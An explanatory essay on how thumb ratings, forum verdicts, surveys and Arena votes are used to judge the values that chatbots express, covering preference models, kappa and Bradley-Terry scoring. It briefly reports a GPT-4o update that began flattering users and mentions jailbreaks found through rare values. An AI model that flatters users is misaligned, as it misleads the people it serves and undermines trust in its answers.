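# How public and user feedback is used to evaluate the values of AI systems

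## What a reaction to a chatbot can say about its values

People react to a chatbot's answers by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, arguing back, choosing between two answers, or posting a screenshot for strangers to laugh at or condemn. Developers, journalists and regulators often treat these reactions as evidence about the system's expressed values, meaning what it treats as good, bad, permitted or forbidden in its answers and actions. The term implies nothing about whether the system has an inner life. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) count as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence an answer, judging from the answers alone.

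### Training and the preference model

A chatbot runs on a language model, which first learns to predict how a piece of text continues. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that success at prediction does not make a model useful or safe. Developers therefore train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual process. The company first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

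People cannot score every answer by hand. Developers therefore often train a second model, a preference model (or reward model), to predict which answer people prefer. They show raters pairs of answers, record the choices, and look for scores that would explain them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the standard assumption, which is that the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its value to the chooser. For two answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), that comes to:

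P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here β measures how consistent the raters are. When β is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows, they come to pick the higher-scoring answer almost always. With β at 1, raters are equally likely to choose either answer if the scores are equal. They choose A about 73% of the time if it leads by one point, and about 88% if it leads by two. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the scores rank answers without showing whether any of them is acceptable, and one answer still wins when both are bad. The formula also doesn't include the reason for a choice.

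Developers can train models directly on user reactions. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people. Once a developer trains a model on these ratings, they are no longer an independent check on the result.

### Why anyone wants to know

Developers try to shape a model's values, but they cannot be sure which values it will express in use. If a student asks for career advice, the answer will reflect some balance between money, fulfilment and the family's expectations, even if nobody at the company decided what that balance should be. Huang and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled 700,000 conversations from eight days in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers called for interpretation more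 than for facts. They then had a language model identify the values in each conversation, which produced a list of 3,307 different values. Most of the common ones were ordinary ("helpfulness", "professionalism"), but a few rare ones, such as "dominance" and "amorality", led the researchers to possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. A survey of this kind describes the values a system expresses, but not whether anyone thinks the system is right. User reactions seem to provide that information.

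Governments and buyers also have reasons to want user feedback on AI systems. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) instructed US federal agencies to require truth-seeking and ideological neutrality in new contracts for language models. Agencies must also ask vendors to give users a way to report outputs that break those principles, though an ordinary inbox is enough. European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on those systems for as long as they are in use, and *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) suggests that user feedback could help providers meet that duty. Buyers sometimes have little other evidence of a model's values. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives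 based on the company's claim that its method produces value-aligned models, which no independent body had evaluated.

### One thumbs-down

In a hypothetical case, a woman suspects her partner of an affair and asks a chatbot whether she should read his private messages while he sleeps. The chatbot advises against it, on the grounds that reading them would be a breach of trust, she might misunderstand what she finds, and she would do better to talk to him. The answer runs to six paragraphs and includes the false statement that reading a partner's messages is a crime in every country, and she gives it a thumbs-down.

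The user's thumb rating is explicit feedback, which is a rating, vote or report that a user gives on purpose. If she had pressed nothing, the developer could still have looked for implicit feedback, which is a reaction inferred from what a user says or does next. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses a list of such reactions from earlier research: praise, rephrasing the request, pointing out an error (with or without a correction), and asking for something the answer left out. For example, she might have reworded her question or told the chatbot that it had the law wrong. If she posts the exchange online or complains to a newspaper, her comments are public reaction, which takes place outside the product.

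*Feedback by Design* (2026) distinguishes prompts, which steer an answer in advance, from feedback, which evaluates it afterwards, but some messages do both. A request for a shorter version, for example, evaluates the previous answer and steers the next one.

A user might give a thumbs-down to a chatbot's advice against snooping on a partner for several reasons. She may disagree with the moral advice because she believes a deceived partner has every right to look. She may accept the advice but resent being lectured. She may have found six paragraphs too much to read at two in the morning. Or she may be a lawyer who was annoyed by the sentence about the law. The developer's records don't distinguish between these reasons, although each calls for a different fix and only the first has much to do with the chatbot's view of privacy.

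The form attached to a feedback button may not show whether a user is reacting to a chatbot's values. Frik and colleagues, working with the online marketplace eBay, inspected feedback tools across popular AI products and found that the multiple-choice options always covered topics such as relevance, accuracy and tone, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. They also watched 13 eBay users try a prototype. The participants disagreed about whether a thumb rated the answer or the whole feature. They readily used the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers, but when a problem seemed serious, some looked instead for a way to report it. The study was small, and the participants were using shopping tools, not asking for moral advice. Still, if people are unsure what they are rating when the subject is an item description, they would probably be no surer when it is a question about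 infidelity.

A user's next message may not reveal what they thought of a chatbot's reply. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 participants noted their private reactions while they chatted with an AI system about tasks of their own choosing. About 72% of the reactions were plainly favourable. The unfavourable ones concerned relevance (11.9%), style of presentation (6.4%) or scope (6.1%), and the remaining 3.4% expressed partial satisfaction. The scheme had no category for moral disagreement, so any such objection would have been counted under another heading. A language model rated how far the user's next message conveyed the private reaction, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully), and the average was 2.0. Three leading models that tried to guess the reactions from the conversation did not do much better, averaging 2.54 for similarity on a five-point scale. A language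 model scored these guesses too, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both averages are well below 5.

### Approval, preference and moral judgement

If she did mean the advice, she could still have been expressing approval, a preference or a moral judgement. Approval is a favourable reaction to an answer, for whatever reason. A preference ranks one answer above another. A moral judgement is a verdict that an act or answer is right or wrong, and it can differ from the other two. She can think the advice is right but dislike it, and she can prefer one answer to another even if she thinks both are wrong or neither is.

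Psychologists find a similar division in how people hold their opinions. According to *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021), people treat a preference as a matter of taste and tolerate those who differ. They treat a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, as binding within a group. A moral conviction feels to them like a fact that holds everywhere, whatever the authorities say. Across 21 political and social issues, the strength of people's moral conviction correlated substantially, though far from perfectly, with their belief that their position was objectively true (0.50) and that it applied universally (0.44).

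The topic of an opinion doesn't show whether a person holds it as a moral principle or a practical preference. One person may support legal abortion on deep principle, and another because they want it as a backstop. Skitka and colleagues therefore insist on asking people, for example, how far their feelings about an issue connect to their core moral beliefs, which a thumb button doesn't record.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that choices reflect impulse, addiction, fashion and social pressure as well as values, and that a record of choices cannot separate them. A person who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether ambition or other people's expectations drove the decision. The raters who supply training data often judge something narrower still, such as how well a response follows its instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues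 call this a judgement of "goodness-of-a-kind", which concerns how well the response does that task and leaves open whether it is good overall.

Research papers often treat preferences and values as the same thing. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a substitute for them. The selection method favored such papers, since each had to cite at least one of four well-known works, three of which are about learning from human preferences or feedback. The people reading the papers also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined its terms. The exact percentages are therefore open to dispute, but they would have to be very far off for the practice to be uncommon.

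### From the reaction to the values

To get from thumbs like hers to the conclusion that the chatbot's values are out of line with human moral judgement, one needs five premises:

1. The reaction is to the value that the answer expressed.
2. The reaction reports a moral judgement.
3. The people who react speak for the people whose judgement matters.
4. What they saw is a fair sample of the system's behaviour.
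5. Their judgement is the right standard.

A thumbs-up needs the same five to count in the chatbot's favour, but more modest conclusions need fewer. A genuine screenshot is enough to show that a chatbot has given a certain answer at least once, no matter who posted it or how untypical the answer is. Claims that use words like "usually" or "most people" are harder to support.

If the tone, the length or the legal mistake provoked her reaction, or if she meant to rate the whole app, she wasn't reacting to the value. Researchers could test this by keeping the advice but cutting the answer to three sentences and correcting the law, then seeing whether her rating changes. Answers also often express several values at once (here respect for privacy, caution, and some faith in talking things over), and a user may object to only one of them.

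Even a reaction to the advice need not be a moral judgement, since she may have hoped for permission and not got it. For *Dating and Relationships in the Digital Age* (2020), Pew Research Center asked 4,860 US adults whether it is ever acceptable to look through a partner's phone without their knowledge; 42% answered never, 28% rarely, 21% sometimes and 8% always. Yet 34% of adults with a partner said they had done it. Some of them may also condemn it, and such a person could easily give good advice a thumbs-down. Or she may have judged that a machine has no business lecturing adults. That is a moral complaint about the chatbot's conduct, and she could make it while agreeing with everything the chatbot said about privacy.

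The people who react to a chatbot's advice may not represent everyone who receives it. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same advice and split roughly as Pew's respondents did, with 700 agreeing with the chatbot and 300 disagreeing. If 1% of those who agree press thumbs-up and 5% of those who disagree press thumbs-down (both rates are invented), the developer sees 7 thumbs up and 15 down. The feedback is then about two to one against advice that most people accept. This distortion is a selection effect, which arises because those who react differ from those who do not. A more basic question is whose judgement should count, since the man whose messages are at stake has no way to rate the advice. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the papers they read did not identify any particular group whose values a system should follow.

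Users see only the answers to their own questions, so they are unlikely to have a fair sample of a chatbot's behaviour. The chatbot might give different advice to a husband than to a wife, or in another language, or after an hour of pleading, and no single user would know. Rare behaviour is even harder to notice. Most of the troubling values that Huang and colleagues found appeared in around 0.01% of the conversations they analysed. At that rate, a person who has 500 such conversations has about a 5% chance of encountering a given value even once. A user's sample also becomes outdated whenever the developer changes the model.

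Even if a representative group of users all reacted sincerely to the right thing, they could still be wrong. Majorities have accepted slavery, and Edelman and colleagues observe that a bare record of preferences would show the later rejection of slavery as an arbitrary change of taste rather than as progress. People also learn and reconsider, so her verdict tonight may differ from her judgement on reflection, after she has read the messages or decided not to. Circumstances that a survey question leaves out can also matter a great deal. If she feared that he was planning to hurt her, many who answered "never" to Pew might want to change their answer.

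Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should help negotiate them. One user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down then does not have to set the standard, which it cannot do. But a person still has to judge what a good assistant would tell her about the phone.

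## Human moral judgement as the standard of comparison

To check the advice about the partner's phone against human moral judgement, a researcher would usually collect people's verdicts on a set of cases, put the same cases to the model and measure how closely the answers match. The result depends on whose verdicts the researcher collects.

A survey can use a representative sample of a whole population, but its short questions leave out most of the circumstances. Paid annotators can judge far more material. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (*Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, 2026) mention a set of 292,000 statements about everyday situations in English-speaking North America, which annotators labelled by how acceptable the action was. They object that such sets often lack the detail of real dilemmas. Community verdicts, which an online forum reaches by voting, concern detailed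 cases because the people who ask for them describe their own quarrels at length.

### How r/AmITheAsshole reaches a verdict

The Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole (AITA) is a common source of community verdicts. *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Stagkos Efstathiadis and Paulino-Passos, 2022) describes how it works. Someone recounts a conflict under a pseudonym and asks whether they were in the wrong. Commenters begin their replies with a label: YTA ("You're the Asshole") if the poster is at fault, NTA if the other party is, ESH if everyone is, and NAH if nobody is. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes a fifth label, INFO, for posts that leave out decisive information. Readers vote on the comments, and the label on the most popular comment becomes the post's verdict.

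The poster decides what to tell the commenters, and the partner or sister in the story usually has no chance to reply. A chatbot that reads the same post has the same information, so the comparison is fair to it, but both are judging a story that may be slanted.

A comment can also win for reasons that have little to do with morality, such as being posted first or being funny. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) points out that Reddit votes carry no explicit moral meaning and are prone to path dependency, in which early votes influence later ones.

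People may follow the majority even when they give their verdicts sincerely. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave 2,159 participants two dilemmas each from the forum and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating. Some participants then saw what share of the forum's users had disagreed with them, but none of the arguments, and everyone answered again. Among those who saw the split, 15.9% of responses weakened, meaning the person changed the verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in the control group. Commenters on the forum can read one another before they write, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same level of agreement among people who judged independently.

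Kostiuk and colleagues also note that Reddit does not reveal its users' cultural backgrounds and that Americans typically dominate its forums. They cite Yudkin and colleagues (2025), who concluded that AITA largely fits US values. As an alternative, Kostiuk's team used 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme, *Sara og Monopolet*, in which a panel of usually three guests advises listeners. One woman asked what to do about a boyfriend who kept seeing his former girlfriend and mentioned it only when questioned. The team compared the actions the panel recommended or discouraged with those in the models' answers. The resulting Danish standard is not neutral either, because the producers may prefer entertaining dilemmas and the guests, many of them celebrities, may avoid controversial opinions on air.

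A single verdict per post also hides how far people disagreed. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, therefore kept all the individual verdicts on 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Developers train models on Reddit, so a model might remember a verdict instead of working one out. To reduce this risk, the researchers had a language model reword each post and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as coming from the forum. They then asked ten models to judge each of the remaining 1,618 dilemmas as many times as people had (32 on average), and compared the shares of human and model verdicts that called the behaviour acceptable.

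For the best single models, the average gap between those shares was 25 percentage points. The gap was small where nearly everyone agreed and rose to about 34 points where people were almost evenly split. In the divided cases, models often returned the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". This consistency is a failure if the aim is to reproduce the range of opinion in a crowd. But a thoughtful person asked 32 times would also give much the same answer, so the gap does not show that the model's answer was bad.

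### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which the model and the people reach the same verdict. This measure can make a model look much better than it is. If people call 80 of 100 cases acceptable, a chatbot that approves of everything agrees with them 80% of the time without distinguishing right from wrong.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that would arise by chance if each side kept its own proportions of verdicts but handed them out at random:

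κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

For the chatbot that approves of everything, the chance of both sides saying "acceptable" is 0.8 × 1, and the chance of both saying "unacceptable" is 0.2 × 0. Chance agreement is therefore 0.80, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. A second chatbot condemns 20 of the cases, 10 of which people also condemn. It wrongly condemns 10 cases and wrongly approves 10, so it also agrees with people 80% of the time. But its chance agreement is (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance.

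Kappa depends on the mix of cases, which makes it risky to compare across datasets. A chatbot that matches people on 90% of the acceptable cases and 90% of the unacceptable ones has a kappa of 0.80 if the two kinds are equally common. If 95% of the cases are acceptable, its kappa falls to about 0.43, even though it is no worse at judging either kind. Neither raw agreement nor kappa reflects how serious a mistake is, so wrongly approving of a beating lowers either score as much as wrongly approving of a broken lunch date. Interpreting the scores fairly also requires knowing how well people agree with each other, because a model can hardly be expected to match people better than they match each other.

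### Praise, blame and the user's job

Chatbots don't often make explicit moral judgements in conversation, but they do encourage and discourage people. In *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, Peterson (2024) tested six models, chosen in June 2024, on 2,016 statements of intent such as "I'm overwhelmed, so I'm just going to blame the government." A language model scored each reply as praise (+1), neutral (0) or criticism (−1). Peterson then subtracted the score for each action's opposite from the score for the action itself, so a model scored highest when it praised the action and criticised the opposite. He compared the results with moral ratings from an earlier survey of 234 people.

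The Spearman correlations between the models' ratings and the human survey ratings ran from 0.65 for Meta's Llama 3 to 0.81 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. A Spearman correlation is 1 if both sides rank the actions in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. These correlations are high, but the actions ranged from helping old people to misinforming a friend, which almost anyone would rank the same way. Within narrower categories of action, the correlations varied more. A model can also rank actions as people do but draw the line between praise and criticism in a different place. The survey had been public since 2021, so some of the models may have been trained on its ratings.

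Peterson noticed that a model has to take sides to agree with people. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet praised or criticised only 35% of statements about news sources, while most models did so for more than 70%, but it took sides on ethical actions about as often as the other models. A researcher who excludes neutral replies will rate a reticent model only on the few subjects where it takes sides.

All these measures assume that a model gives the same judgement whoever is asking. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, tested that assumption on two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each of 12,000 conversations, the user mentioned one of 20 professions, discussed the work in morally neutral terms for a few turns, and then asked the model to rate the wrongness of one of ten acts from 0 to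 100. The acts included killing, cheating and breaking the law. The user never expressed a moral opinion.

The ratings shifted with the user's profession for every act. Gemini rated killing near the top of the scale for every profession, but GPT-4.1-mini's average rating for breaking the law differed by 36.2 points between the professions that received the most lenient and the harshest ratings. For depriving someone of pleasure, the difference was 36.8 points. Some shifts matched the user's work. For example, GPT-4.1-mini rated cheating most harshly when the user was a casino pit boss. The study had no baseline without a profession because, in trials, the models attributed one to the user anyway. It therefore can't show which ratings a profession has distorted. Larger models that reason before answering might give more consistent ratings, but a score obtained with one kind of user may not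 hold for another.

### People compare AI with human advice

Researchers can also ask people to judge a model's moral reasoning directly, without an answer key. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages on why an act was or was not wrong. In each pair, GPT-4 had written one passage, and the other was the best of the answers from 68 students on an introductory philosophy course. Participants, who did not know that a computer was involved, rated GPT-4's passages as more virtuous, fair, trustworthy and intelligent, and agreed with them more, but saw no clear difference in compassion. GPT-4's overall lead was consistent but modest, with a median of 1.4 on a scale that ran to 10.

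The participants then learned that a computer had written one passage in each pair, and 80% of them correctly identified it more than half the time. Many cited its word choice and length, which suggests that style could have influenced the earlier ratings. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, makes that argument. The verdicts may have had little effect on the ratings. In the pair about an armed robbery, for instance, both passages condemned the robber, so participants could only choose between explanations.

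Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column. They used 20 dilemmas from the column and gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to reduce differences in style. People who rated single pieces of advice found the two sources about equally useful. Others, who chose between the two without knowing the source, preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Lay participants chose it 59.6% of the time. The figures for a panel of academics and clergy (55.5%) and for business students (51.3%) were too close to 50% to rule out chance. An earlier experiment by Dillion and colleagues, which Meincke and colleagues summarise, likewise found that people rated advice from GPT-4o above that of both ordinary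 Americans and the Ethicist.

People judge advice partly by who they believe wrote it. In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues asked one group, before they had seen any advice, whether they would rather hear from a human expert or an AI system, and 72.6% chose the human. Among participants who read both answers, 53.2% of those told who wrote each one preferred the human's, compared with 46.3% of those not told. In *A moral Turing test*, which used older GPT-3.5 models, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) similarly found that participants agreed less with moral judgements they believed came from AI, whatever the true source. But these participants formed their own beliefs about the source, so some may have attributed a judgement to AI because they disliked it. Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned which participants were told the source, so their experiment is better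 evidence that knowing the source itself affects people's preferences.

These experiments measure how useful or well reasoned people find moral advice. This is closer to measuring approval than to showing that the advice is right. A fluent argument for a bad course of action might also score well.

### When the majority is wrong or divided

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, examine and reject an argument for trusting a crowd's moral verdicts that is based on Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the theorem, if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and the probability approaches certainty as the crowd grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each voter is wrong more often than not,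 the majority is less likely to be right than a single voter. With 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

Collective human judgement is a reliable standard only if people are usually right about the question at hand. Schuster and Kilov point out that engineers can check this for face recognition with photographs of people whose identities they already know, but nobody has an equivalent check for a contested moral question. They imagine a society in which most people wrongly believe that it is right to endanger the old to protect the young, perhaps because their culture glorifies youth or values people by their economic output. Adding more voters would only reinforce the mistake. An evaluation that treated their verdicts as correct would score a model higher for repeating the mistake than for avoiding it.

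Schuster and Kilov claim only that a reasonable person could think favouring the young is wrong, not that it is wrong. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, they expect such disagreement to be permanent in a free society, since people can hold opposing moral views that are each coherent and compatible with tolerance and respect for individual rights. The fact that one view is more common gives the minority no reason to think that they are mistaken.

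A defender of public opinion can reply that agreement matters for legitimacy even where it doesn't settle what is right. Voters on the losing side accept an election result because the procedure was fair, and those who build systems on crowdsourced moral judgements, including the developers of the moral-advice model Delphi, usually defend the practice on such political grounds. Schuster and Kilov answer that supplying judgements is not much like voting. In a referendum on whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list, citizens could debate the proposal and would know what their votes meant. People who label sample transplant cases for an AI system have no such debate, and they cannot tell what policy the system will learn or how their answers will affect it.

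They object to letting crowd judgements decide what is right, which a comparison doesn't require. A researcher can report that a chatbot is stricter about reading a partner's messages than most Americans are, without saying who is right. But once a developer trains the model to raise its agreement score, the objection applies, because the raters' judgements then shape the advice everyone else receives.

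## Ratings, votes and remarks gathered inside the product

Developers collect chatbot users' reactions through buttons, votes and records of what users type and do. Most people use a chatbot to get something, such as a recipe or a working spreadsheet, and give feedback only in passing, if at all. Unlike respondents to a survey about values, they are not asked for moral judgments.

### Thumbs and comment boxes

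A thumb rating shows the developer whether a user judged a particular answer good or bad. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) examined what else users of OpenAI's ChatGPT could report. In May 2023, clicking either thumb opened a window where users could write a comment and tick boxes based on a formula popular among developers, that a model should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Users who requested a second answer could mark it as better, worse or the same. By May 2024, OpenAI had replaced the open text box with a list of categories, and it sometimes showed users two answers and asked them to choose.

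Of the three words in the formula, "harmless" comes closest to covering a moral complaint, but it doesn't fit the complaint that an answer is preachy or disloyal. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that users also rate alone, with no way to discuss an answer with other users or submit a joint complaint, and that they can't change a rating once they have sent it. The woman who asked about her partner's phone might give the advice a thumbs-down and later be grateful for it, but the developer would still have the thumbs-down on record.

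Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. About 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had rated a regenerated answer, and 29% had written a comment. The 152 commenters gave their main reason for writing their latest comment. The most common reason was to contribute to AI development, followed by to comment on their own use of the system, to report a bug and to suggest a feature. The least common of the listed reasons was to express a social or ethical concern. Only 11% of the commenters had ever heard back from OpenAI.

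Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this pattern to the design of the interface. OpenAI asked for reports of harmful answers when it launched ChatGPT, and ran a competition for them with prizes of $500 in credits, yet users still treated feedback as a way to improve performance. The survey can't confirm that the interface was the cause, because every respondent had used much the same one. Perhaps few of them had an ethical complaint to make. A better test would give some users a form with a question about whether the answer was right or wrong to give, and compare their comments with those of users who see the ordinary form. The respondents were also early adopters, mostly young and male, and 41% had worked with AI or data science tools beyond casual exploration before they tried ChatGPT.

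The company that runs the chatbot receives the ratings and decides what to do with them. Cooper and Zafiroglu had no access to the feedback, so they relied on what people remembered sending. They report one use that OpenAI has disclosed: feedback on false answers helped train the reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. A developer can check a complaint about a false answer against the facts, but it has no such check for a complaint that an answer was callous.

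### Who presses the button

Even if every thumbs up or down had a clear meaning, the total could mislead because of the selection effect. Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations (5%) leave the user dissatisfied, and that satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 5%. The 9,500 satisfied users give 95 thumbs up, and the 500 dissatisfied users give 25 thumbs down. The developer sees 120 ratings, of which 21% are negative, about four times the true rate of dissatisfaction.

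The developer can't detect this distortion from the counts alone. If 21% of conversations had gone badly and everyone had rated 1.2% of the time, the result would also have been 95 thumbs up and 25 down. What links the ratings to the truth is the relative willingness of the two groups to rate:

thumbs down / thumbs up = (dissatisfied / satisfied) × (rating rate of dissatisfied / rating rate of satisfied)

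In the example, 25/95 equals 500/9,500 multiplied by 5. A developer who knew the factor of 5 could divide it out, but to find it they would have to ask a random sample of users, including those who never press anything.

Even if that factor is unknown, a trend can be informative as long as the factor stays the same. If the share of dissatisfied users doubled to 10%, the negative share of ratings would rise from 21% to 36%, which correctly shows an increase but not its size. But if a redesign made the thumbs-up button easier to reach, and satisfied users began to rate 2% of the time, the negative share would fall to 12% even though satisfaction had not changed.

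Whether people give feedback also varies with how much they have used AI. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak. Still, people who rarely use a chatbot, or who gave it up because they disliked its advice, would have little influence on the overall feedback.

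### Side-by-side choices and A/B tests

When a chatbot shows a user two answers and asks which is better, the same person judges both, so it matters less whether that person rates generously or harshly. But the developer learns only which answer the user preferred.

A choice between answers can reveal preferences only about the ways they differ. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) calls these differences "measurable preferences" and calls the ones that predict people's choices "expressed preferences". If both answers tell the woman to leave the phone alone, but one uses bullet points, her choice reveals nothing about her view of privacy. The way a developer produces the answers therefore limits what it can learn from people's choices. The paper compares two sets of conversations in which people received the same instruction, to talk with a model about matters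 involving values. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, a single model had to write four answers reflecting diverse values, and those answers differed more in substance.

Even a clear pattern of choices can be easy to misread. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than answers that didn't, after Movva and colleagues adjusted for length. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the questions, so people were rejecting irrelevant answers. A developer who saw only the choices might think the participants didn't care about the environment, though 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A preference model trained on those choices could learn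 to give lower scores to answers that raise environmental concerns, even where those concerns matter.

In an A/B test, the developer randomly gives some users one version of the chatbot and the rest another, then compares the results. Users don't need to know about the test. In its 2025 account of how it releases models, OpenAI described giving a promising new version to a small number of users and comparing thumb ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Because the groups are assigned at random, they should be alike, and a tendency for unhappy users to rate more often should affect both results in much the same way.

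Random assignment doesn't show why ratings changed, though. If a new version is faster, friendlier and more permissive about snooping, and its ratings go up, the developer can't tell which change users liked unless it tests each one separately. The developer also decides whether anyone outside the company sees the result.

### Arena votes and how they become scores

Researchers outside the companies know much more about the votes on Arena, a public website previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types any question, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting for one, declaring a tie or choosing "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose this method because they doubted that so many people would apply one grading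 standard consistently. Each voter therefore decides what "better" means. By January 2024, the site had received about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

Visitors must agree to the public release of their data before using the site. According to LMArena's *FAQ*, the company may publish conversations without identifying the user, and it shares a portion of the votes with researchers. Only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the public ranking. AI companies can also enter unreleased models under codenames. Such a model joins the ranking only if its developer decides to release it and it meets the site's requirements.

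To rank the models, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for turning paired comparisons into scores. It uses the same formula as a preference model, with β set to 1, but each score s belongs to a whole language model and not to a single answer:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sA − sB)))

A computer searches for the set of scores that would make the recorded votes most probable. If A beats B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so A's score should be 1.10 higher than B's. If B beats C 60% of the time, B's score should be 0.41 higher than C's. A's score is then 1.51 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that A will beat C about 82% of the time, even if no one has compared the two directly.

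Leaderboards usually convert these scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Small leads mean little. In sample results included with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's release of its ranking code, OpenAI's o3 is 12 points ahead of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which corresponds to winning about 52% of their contests.

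The experimental Maverick also shows that real votes can produce a score for a model the public does not get. Meta entered this version in the arena at about the time it released a different one to the public. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared the two versions' answers to the same questions and found that the arena version was wordier and more enthusiastic in almost every case.

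A single score leaves out several things about a model's values, including when users find neither answer acceptable. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed 128,317 English-language votes from 2024 and 2025, and in 15% of them the user had chosen "both are bad". The Bradley-Terry formula allows only A or B to win, so Fradkin and colleagues had to add a third option to keep those votes.

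Moral questions also have little effect on a model's overall rating when they are a small share of all questions. Suppose that two models are equally good and that 2% of questions involve a moral problem (an invented figure). If one model starts giving moral advice so bad that it loses every one of those contests, its overall win rate drops from 50% to 49%, which lowers its rating by about 7 points. Slightly better formatting in its answers to the other 98% could make up the loss.

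Formatting seems to influence votes. Findeis and colleagues took 10,000 arena conversations from the summer of 2024 and had a language model identify which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. They measured how well each trait matched the votes by multiplying Cohen's kappa by the share of pairs in which the answers differed on that trait. Structured formatting scored highest at 0.17, followed by length at 0.16, factual correctness at 0.11 and confident statements at 0.10. Admitting limits or uncertainty scored −0.05, so voters tended to slightly prefer answers that did this less. These scores are small on a scale from −1 to 1, and the traits overlap, since longer answers often have more formatting.

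Arena can adjust for some of this. Its *FAQ* explains that the Bradley-Terry model can include other features of the answers, which the site uses for "style control". In effect, the calculation estimates how much a feature such as length affects the votes and removes that effect. But style control can't recover moral judgements that voters didn't record.

Some votes reward answers that most developers would call unsafe. Arena voters tend to vote against refusals, and Movva and colleagues measured the effect by reversing votes in which a user had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. This changed the scores of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. The original scores alone don't show which models lost points for refusing unsafe requests.

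The score also averages over people. Fradkin and colleagues estimated each user's tastes from the votes and calculated that 53% of users would do better with a model other than the one that best suits the average user. Those tastes concerned qualities such as accuracy, length and formatting, but averaging would also hide disagreements about privacy or loyalty.

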